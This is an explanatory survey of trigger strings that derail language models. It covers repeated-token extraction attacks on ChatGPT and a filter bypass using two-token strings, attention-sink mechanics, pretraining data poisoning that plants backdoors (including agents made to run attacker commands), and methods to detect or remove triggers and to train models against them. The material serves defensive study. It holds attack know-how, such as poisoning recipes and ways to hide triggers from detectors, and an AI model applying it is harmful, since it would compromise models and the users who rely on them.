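The trigger string in the Claude report is made of ordinary words and punctuation. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that after a certain short phrase, Claude Opus 5 wrote what looked like other people's prompts. Hruss first suspected a leak of private conversations, then concluded that the model was continuing the user's message as if it were unfinished. One commenter got this behaviour about 70% of the time after changing the punctuation, while another failed in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. Others thought Anthropic had already patched the website. A post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) describes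 sending the model punctuation 649 times to study a related trigger, a divider that also seemed to make it treat the user's turn as unfinished. These triggers seem to make the model misidentify whose turn it is, and replacing rare tokens wouldn't prevent this because common words and punctuation are among the best-trained entries in any vocabulary.

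## Why repeating one word derails a model

A common word that causes no trouble on its own can derail a model if it appears hundreds of times in a row. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, to repeat a word forever. ChatGPT repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into other text. This is the opposite of an ordinary repetition loop, in which a model can't stop repeating.

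Much of the new text was nonsense, but a small part was copied from the training data. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as copied if at least 50 tokens in a row matched something in nine terabytes of web text. They spent $200 on queries and recovered over 10,000 different passages, including poems, computer code and people's contact details. ChatGPT produced copied text about 150 times as often as it had under earlier attacks. In the strongest configuration, copies made up over 5% of the output, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

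The attack worked only with single-token words, and some worked over 100 times better than others. Nasr and colleagues also tested a related model whose probabilities they could see. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

Nasr and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, but they guessed that a long run of one word might cause the drift by acting like the special token that separates documents in pretraining. The model learns to ignore everything before that token. In LLaMA 7B, they found that the query vectors of the repeated tokens quickly became similar to that of the special token at the start of a text.

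### OpenAI's response

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings on 30 August 2023 and published them on 28 November. By then, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT also flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service.

The filter missed repeated strings of two tokens. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how a security team at Dropbox put thousands of copies of such strings into prompts. GPT-3.5 responded with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking these prompts too.

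This is consistent with the finding about one-token words, because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word, while Dropbox filled the prompt with copies. When Dropbox instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, the model repeated it for over 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out.

In an earlier test, Dropbox put 16,000 copies of a common word between two unrelated questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and repeated one sentence until it reached the token limit. The repeated words had apparently kept the model from using the text before them.

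### Attention sinks

In most language models, later positions direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call a position that draws this much attention an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) measured this on 64-token passages and found that 99% of attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B gave the first position more than 30% of their attention on average.

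That first position normally holds a special start token. Without the token, the figure was still 92% in Llama but dropped from 98% to 3% in Mistral-7B, so Mistral-7B's attention sink depends much more on the start token.

Sinks are probably useful. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. A sink can take that weight while adding little to the head's output. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also cites analyses in which sinks reduce the information lost when a model compresses a long text into a few vectors.

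### How a model marks its first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how LLaMA-2-7B creates its sink. Besides attention, each layer contains neurons, simple units that add something to a token's vector when the vector matches a certain pattern. The sink forms in three steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the heads in this layer give more weight to other tokens than to the token itself. The first token has no others to draw on, so it receives only its own value vector, while later tokens receive a mixture.
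2. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to the unmixed vector and make it far larger than the others.
3. The enlarged vector attracts attention in the layers that follow.

After the first attention layer, the output of a single neuron was enough to separate first tokens from later ones. The layer detects a first token only indirectly, by the lack of any different token to draw information from. When one token is repeated, every copy has the same value vector, so averaging them gives that same vector. The model therefore marks and enlarges the copies as it does the first token. The word's meaning plays no part in this, so the effect may have little in common with the way a word seems to lose its meaning when a person keeps repeating it.

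Kiya and colleagues tested this account by intervening in five models. Changing the first token's position number barely weakened the sink in any of them. They then forced the 16th token of ordinary passages to attend only to itself. The share of heads in which that token acted as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. This is good causal evidence that attending only to itself can make a token a sink, at least outside Mistral.

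*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where every position in a run of one repeated token behaved like a sink.

### Why the prompt loses its influence

In a real prompt, at least a start token comes before the run, so the copies also draw on earlier text. Suppose one earlier token has the value (0, 1), the repeated token has the value (1, 0), and attention is spread evenly. The last copy gets (0.5, 0.5) when there is one copy, (0.9, 0.1) when there are 9, and (0.999, 0.001) when there are 999. The result approaches (1, 0), which is what a single copy would get with no text before it.

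Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a fixed piece of text is followed by *n* copies of a token, then as *n* grows, the model's internal vector for the last copy converges to the vector the model would compute if that token were the entire input.

Real attention isn't spread evenly, but there is a limit to how much a model can favour one token over another. No token can therefore take more than *C*/*n* of the weight, where *C* is a constant for the model. If the text before the run has *k* tokens, it gets at most *kC*/*n* in total, and after one attention layer

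distance from the lone token's vector ≤ 2*rkC*/*n*

where *r* is the length of the longest value vector. If *k* is 20 and *C* is 5, for example, the earlier text gets at most 10% of the weight after 1,000 copies and 1% after 10,000. An instruction at the start of the prompt stays the same length while the run grows, so its share shrinks towards zero.

For deeper models, Yona and colleagues argue that each further layer can magnify the remaining difference by at most a fixed factor. Their published proof compares only the last tokens, but a layer draws on every position, including early copies that still differ from the lone token. The theorem still holds because, for any chosen tolerance, only a fixed number of early copies differ from the lone token by more than that, and their share of the weight shrinks as the run grows.

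The theorem covers models that use position only in the queries and keys, as most current ones do. It doesn't specify how many copies a model needs, and the number could in principle exceed the longest input the model accepts. In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer's output came close to that of a lone token within 500 copies. Short runs are much less effective when a different token comes first. In Kiya and colleagues' 64-token inputs, repeating one token throughout gave every position in Llama-3.2-3B an enlarged vector, but starting with a single different token prevented this for all the copies that followed.

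### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues looked for the neurons that contribute most to the first token's vector and set their output to zero. This greatly reduced the size of the vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones, so the same neurons enlarge both. They found such neurons in all four models they examined:

| Model | Copies needed to create sinks | Neurons responsible |
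|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

In LLaMA-2, repeating some tokens, including "Another" and "dust", created no sinks. The theorem implies that a long enough run of any token ends up like that token alone, so either these runs were too short or these tokens wouldn't form a sink even in first position.

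The ablation shows what enlarges the vectors, but not that enlarged vectors make the model stop repeating. Yona and colleagues support that second claim with two examples from LLaMA-1 in which suppressing the extra sinks corrected the output, but they didn't measure how often this works.

They also don't explain why the model then produces memorised text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts asking for repetition to Llama 2 70B, which stopped repeating on 78% of them. Before it produced memorised text, its next-token probabilities became unusually spread out for a sustained stretch. This pattern would fit a model that is cut off from its prompt and has little to base a prediction on, but other kinds of confusion could cause it too.

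### Why a filter for repetition isn't enough

A run of different tokens can have the same effect if the first attention layer handles them alike. For many tokens in LLaMA-2, a single attention head does most of the marking, and the head varies by token. Yona and colleagues grouped tokens by head and built inputs from one group. Even with just two different tokens from the same group and no start token, both tokens got enlarged vectors, when normally only the first would.

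A filter for exact repetition would miss such an input because no token occurs twice. The filter checks only the text, while the weakness is in how the model's first layer detects a lack of different tokens. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argued in 2023 that blocking one exploit leaves the underlying vulnerability in place.

We don't know how dangerous these mixed runs are in practice. Yona and colleagues measured the size of the vectors, not how often the model derailed, and they found this particular grouping by head only in LLaMA-2.

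The two-token strings from Dropbox may be a related case. In a long run of two alternating tokens, each copy receives a blend of the two tokens' values, which need not resemble either one. The earlier text still loses its influence, but the copies should look like first tokens only if the first layer treats the two tokens alike. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because their weights aren't public.

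### The patch and its side effects

Yona and colleagues' repair changes only the neurons that create the sink. While the model reads a prompt, a short program records each of these neurons' output at the second token, where it is normally small, and copies that value to every later position. It also applies the value to each token the model generates. The first token keeps its sink, but these neurons can no longer create one at any other token.

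They measured the side effects on five benchmarks. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for the LLaMA models, where most scores hardly moved. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by about 0.7 points on average, so the patch may have made that model slightly worse. They report no benchmark results for Llama 3.

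The theorem also still applies to a patched model. The patch stops the copies from becoming sinks, but the text before the run still gets a smaller share of the attention as the run grows. A patched model could therefore still lose track of an instruction if the run is long enough, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't fully remove the weakness.

### Whether current models still fail

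Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test with 3,750 prompts, each filled with copies of one of 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.0 Flash models diverged about 69% of the time and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%. When they didn't diverge, they had often refused to repeat the character or seemed confused by the request. Only about 0.2% of the diverged output matched training data, and the matches were often boilerplate code or web text.

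As of 2025, repetition still derailed a leading company's models more often than not, although it rarely exposed memorised text. The 2026 studies of sinks examined smaller open models and measured internal vectors rather than answers. Their results suggest that the mechanism is still common, but don't show how often the largest models released in 2026 derail.

Some newer designs may be less vulnerable. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as part of a growing effort to reduce attention sinks. A model without strong sinks would have no enlarged vectors to misplace, but a long run of one token would still dilute the rest of the prompt.

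## Trigger strings planted in training data

A planted trigger, also called a backdoor, is a trigger string that someone taught the model by tampering with its training data. The attacker chooses the phrase first, then adds training examples that link it to the unwanted output, whereas a search like GCG looks for any string that works on a finished model. The phrase can be anything, including an ordinary word that a perplexity filter would let through. This section leaves out the "natural backdoors" that Rando and Vaiter found by search, because nobody planted them.

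*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A developer trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts a short phrase in front of some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The trained model still corrects users unless the phrase is present, so testing would reveal the phrase only if someone guessed it.

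Pretraining data is the easiest training data for attackers to reach, because much of it comes from public web pages. Attackers might not want to harm users. For example, a website owner could plant a trigger in the data that makes models output gibberish, then include it on their own pages to stop models from using those pages.

### Gibberish that survives alignment training

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trigger planted in pretraining still works in a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. They then applied clean instruction tuning and preference alignment.

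The finished models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model exceeded 100. Without the trigger, the models' responses had the same perplexity as those of unpoisoned models, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well, and 0.001% still had a clear effect.

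A trigger that made the models repeat their prompts also survived alignment training, but one meant to unlock harmful answers didn't. The models often responded to the second trigger with degenerate text instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour.

They estimate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a typical training set by editing Wikipedia alone. But all their models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether a trigger needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. The difference matters because 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set is 100 million tokens, a lot of text to get past a developer's filters.

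### 250 documents

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute separated the two possibilities. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built each poisoned document in three steps:

1. Take the first 0 to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, choosing the length at random.
2. Add the trigger.
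3. Add 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

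To test a model, they had it continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity suits this test because random tokens are hard to predict even for a model that has learned to produce them. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size, as these approximate results from charts published by Anthropic show:

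| Model | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Increase in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned documents in its training data but showed the weakest effect. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

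### Why the number of documents matters

Success does not seem to depend on the share of poisoned data. If it did, an attacker who needs 250 documents for the 600M model would need about 5,400 for the 13B model. But in both the 7B and 13B models, the trigger began to work after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. The runs with only 100 probably ended just before the trigger would have begun to work.

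A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Even a large amount of it therefore teaches the model little about what should normally follow the trigger, and does little to counteract the poisoned examples. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned examples to learn a trigger. They tested this on Pythia-6.9B with a trigger that switches the output from English to German. When they put more poisoned examples in each step, the model needed more of them in total, as the hypothesis predicts. They leave it for further study.

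General damage to a model follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the increase in a model's perplexity on clean text grew with the share of corrupted training data, roughly as a power law. In that case, clean and corrupted text do compete to shape the same predictions.

Clean data can still weaken a trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German trigger slowly became less reliable. But *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can also strengthen a trigger in small models. A model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before. When the poisoned examples were only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples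 without the trigger, the rate with the trigger rose to 16%. Clarke and colleagues explain that the contrast teaches the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead of the task.

### More complex behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, planted only simple behaviours in pretraining, and didn't test whether those triggers survive alignment training. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training than to plant gibberish output. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

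Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was supposed to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the finished agents did so at least once in 32 tries on this share of prompts:

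| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file paths worked even if they never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing normal software. Imitation conversations, like those Zhang and colleagues used, reached only 3.2% with the file paths on the 4B model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

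This kind of behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4B agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. The results in the table required about 500,000 documents. The number needed may stay constant as models grow, but it depends on the behaviour.

Larger models were easier to poison in these experiments, but this isn't true of all poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison that made models favour one answer over another without a trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65M parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709M and 1.3B kept less than 15%.

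### Why adversarial training can't target an unknown trigger

Adversarial training needs inputs that make the model fail. A model with a planted trigger responds properly to every prompt that lacks the trigger, so training on those prompts does little to change how it responds to the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason ordinary safety training can make a poisoned model look safe.

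Guessing a planted trigger longer than one token is impractical. Gradient search also has little signal to guide it, because phrases that resemble the trigger often have no effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, such phrases rarely set off the planted behaviour.

A search can also find a string that produces the target output but isn't the planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran GCG and related methods on poisoned models and found ordinary adversarial suffixes, but never the trigger. Training on those suffixes might make the model resist them, but it wouldn't necessarily affect the trigger.

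A trigger is much easier to defend against once someone finds it. Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train poisoned models to output their own triggers, rewarding candidates that caused the unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning the models to respond properly to the recovered triggers then reduced the attack success rate by 73% on average. A filter that looked for the triggers in prompts was 95.6% accurate.

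### How well defenders find triggers

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

The best method in the benchmark tried candidate triggers one at a time. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the planted trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

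These results are too optimistic for a real defender, who wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't deliberately include it on the list. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain a given token only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would solve this for single tokens, but there are 16 billion two-token phrases. A trigger can also rank first without standing out much from other tokens. On one model that was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to safe.

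Khilar avoids guessing by comparing the weights of a suspect model with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The method measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token, relative to the same measurement in clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger during training without making it less effective, and the method then failed every time. The method also needs a trusted starting model, so it can't find a trigger planted during that model's pretraining.

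Other results vary widely. Khilar cites a method that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms, and a competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of triggers, no better than a baseline of random sentences. There are also proofs that some triggers are undetectable by any efficient test, but they assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, so they may not apply to one who can only poison the data.

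### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a trigger without knowing what it is. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted a second trigger that caused the same behaviour as the unknown one, then trained the model to respond properly to the second trigger. This also removed most of the unknown trigger's effect.

They tried this because different triggers for the same behaviour changed the model's internal vectors in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, also found shared components in models of up to 24 billion parameters with planted triggers that switch the output language. Of the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten normally most involved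 in choosing the output language.

Iwahana and colleagues tested triggers that made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence:

| Defence | Random string | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals without the trigger | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
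| Pruning (removing half of the fine-tuned weights) | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy trigger | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

In the random-string test, Llama's utility rose slightly with the dummy trigger, from 5.30 to 5.44 out of 10, whereas BEEAR cut it to 1.59. On Mistral-7B, the dummy trigger lowered utility from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

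Pruning also gave mixed results in *ToxScreen*. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of triggers for harmful answers from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about 75% of their MMLU score. When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90% of the heads, triggers for hostile responses became more effective. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off triggers in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to the models' internal vectors. A general-purpose vector worked no better than a random one, and building the more effective vector required knowing the trigger.

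The dummy method requires the defender to know what the attacker wanted the trigger to do. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a dummy trigger for insults, doing so didn't reliably disable a trigger for harmful answers. They also didn't test an attacker who designs a trigger to work through different internal changes from the dummy's. All their unknown triggers came from fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the method would remove a gibberish trigger planted in pretraining, like those of Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues.

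## Training a model on the strings that broke it

A developer who finds a trigger string can make a training example by pairing the prompt that contains it with the answer the model should have given. In adversarial training, developers do this repeatedly, searching for trigger strings again after each update.

In late 2025 an automated search by OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), and the company trained the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser to resist them. The search uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it prioritizes attacks that still succeed. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), the company acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

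### The minimax objective and the practical loss

Researchers write adversarial training as a minimax problem, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side maximises:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over s in S of L(θ; x + s, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, *x* a prompt, *y* the answer the developer wants, *S* the set of strings the attacker may use, *s* a string from that set, and *L* the loss on *y*. The attacker picks the most damaging string for the current weights, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that this string does little harm. No known search reliably finds the most damaging string, so in practice the model is trained on the most damaging one found.

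Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, credit *HarmBench* (2024) with the first version for large language models. It includes a term for ordinary prompts, since a model trained only on attacks could forget everything else. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, use a simple form with two parts:

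total loss = α · adversarial loss + (1 − α) · utility loss

adversarial loss = −log p(good answer | prompt + string)

utility loss = −log p(normal answer | normal prompt)

They set α to 0.2, and each batch of 64 examples contained 8 attacked prompts and 56 normal ones.

In these experiments, the attacked prompts were harmful requests with a suffix added, and the good answer was one of four stock refusals. Neither part of the loss covers harmless questions with a string added, so a model that refused every prompt ending in gibberish would score well on both. To fix a model that produces degenerate output in response to a string, a developer would have to add that string to harmless questions and train the model to give the normal answers.

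Wolf and colleagues use a similar method, consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way however the prompt is split into tokens. But when they trained a model only on harmless prompts, tokenization attacks on harmful requests still succeeded 31.5% of the time, down from 40%. A developer who wants a model to respond consistently to harmless prompts and also resist these attacks probably needs to train it on both harmless and harmful prompts.

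### One training step

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds a string that makes the model repeat "pancake". With the string present, "Canberra" has a probability of .02. The batch also contains a normal prompt, "How many days are in a week?", after which "Seven" has a probability of .60. All these numbers are invented. With α at 0.2, the total loss is

0.2 × 3.91 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 1.19

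The trainer then adjusts the weights slightly. The probability of "Canberra" rises to .05 and that of "Seven" falls to .59, which brings the total down to 0.2 × 3.00 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 1.02. The program attacks the updated model again, because a different string may now do more damage.

The logarithm shifts the emphasis as training proceeds. At the start, raising "Canberra" by .01 lowers the total by .081, while raising "Seven" by .01 lowers it by only .013. Once "Canberra" reaches .50, another .01 lowers the total by only .004, and the normal prompt matters more. The loss therefore gives much more weight to a string that breaks the model than to one the model already handles.

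### Blocking a string or removing the weakness

A developer can reject every prompt that contains a published trigger string. This stops people who copy the string but leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker can run the search again and find another. *SALSA* (2026) makes this easier by learning a distribution of suffixes, from which an attacker can draw many different ones that work across requests and models. Dropbox similarly got past OpenAI's filter for repeated single tokens by repeating two-token strings.

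Training on a single string could have the same limitation if the model learns only to ignore that string. A developer can check by searching for other strings that derail the trained model. If the search quickly finds one, the training has removed only one example of the weakness.

### Filters, paraphrasing and an early attempt at training

GCG strings are usually gibberish, so a developer might hope to reject improbable prompts instead of training the model to resist them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on five models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their filter rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) than any of the plain requests in a collection of harmful ones. It caught nearly every GCG string.

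However, the filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average. A stricter version, which checked the text ten tokens at a time, flagged 8.9%. If one prompt in 10,000 carried an attack, the stricter version would stop nearly 900 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

Two of those defences change the prompt before the model reads it. Paraphrasing has another model, in this case ChatGPT, reword the prompt. Retokenization splits words into smaller tokens at random, which can break up the combination that a string relies on. The table gives attack success rates:

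| Condition | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without a string | 5% | 31% |
| With a GCG string | 79% | 96% |
| With a string, after paraphrasing | 5% | 33% |
| With a string, after retokenization | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the string's effect, but it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% to 15%. An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used a LLaMA-2 model as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

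Training was much less effective. Jain and colleagues thought that searching for adversarial strings during training would take too much computation, so they used harmful requests written by people, paired with refusals, for about a fifth of the training examples. The success rate of GCG strings changed by about one percentage point or less. When they also trained the model to make harmful responses less probable, it repeated "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. Even when they reduced harmful requests to 5% of the examples, the model repeated a single token for almost every prompt.

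A likely reason is that the added objective had no lower bound. It rewarded lowering a probability from .001 to .0001 as much as lowering it from .1 to .01, so training kept pushing the probability down long after the harmful text had become very unlikely. *HarmBench* uses −log(1 − *p*) for the same purpose. This loss is .105 when *p* is .1 and only .001 when *p* is .001, so lowering *p* further barely reduces it.

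Perplexity filters looked stronger in 2023 than they do now. When Jain and colleagues made GCG aim for low perplexity as well, its 20-token strings worked only 32% of the time and mostly failed the stricter filter. Newer attacks don't face such a hard compromise:

- Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, report that BEAST, which builds its suffix from tokens that a language model finds likely, got past their filter on a random sample of prompts.
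- *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes suffixes with a perplexity 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than GCG's. A filter that scored only the suffix might catch more of them, but nobody had tested this.
- In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), removing the most improbable fifth of attack prompts left 213 from GCG, of which 61 worked. It left 1,038 from AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts, and 419 of those worked.

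The overlap can be worse when the attack is in a document. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured how often an adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a clean one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 55% on general questions. On financial questions it was 20%, because the adversarial documents were more fluent than real financial writing.

A word repeated 1,000 times would pass a perplexity filter too, because it is extremely predictable.

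There is still a case for filtering. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) points out that developers must repeat adversarial training for every new model but can put the same filter in front of any model. A filter is an easy way to stop crude attacks, but it can't replace training against strings that look normal.

### Searching inside every training step

The minimax formula calls for a new search at every update. *HarmBench* gives the time for one GCG string on a 7-billion-parameter model as 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. At 500 updates with eight strings each, the searches alone would take over 1,300 processor-hours. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, still describe adversarial training as computationally infeasible for modern language models. (Some researchers avoid the token search by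 disturbing the model's internal vectors instead.)

The method in *HarmBench*, called R2D2, saves time by keeping its strings. One update changes the weights only slightly, so a string that worked before the update is a good starting point for the next search. R2D2 stores 180 strings with their target outputs and repeats this loop:

1. Draw eight strings from the pool at random.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
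3. Update the weights to make the target outputs less probable and a refusal more probable, while also training on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool.

The restarts keep the pool varied. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours, about a tenth of the processor time for the separate searches.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust models. The Llama models differ from it in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2 alone. Zephyr 7B is a better comparison because it had nearly the same training without R2D2. New GCG searches could reach a low loss on Zephyr but not on the R2D2 model. So the training did more than block the strings in the pool, although a stronger search might still succeed.

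R2D2 improved robustness to every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request.

Howe and colleagues also used a growing pool to train classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to the pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%.

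During training, the adversarial string had always come at the end of the prompt. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, but no model reliably resisted a string at the very beginning. The models had apparently learned to resist strings near the end, so a developer who expects attacks elsewhere would have to include them in the training.

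Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. For a model of fixed size, doubling the computing power used for adversarial training meant the attacker needed more to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. The computing power needed for attack, relative to defence, rose with model size. If that trend continues, defence could eventually take less computing power than attack, but their measurements don't reach that point.

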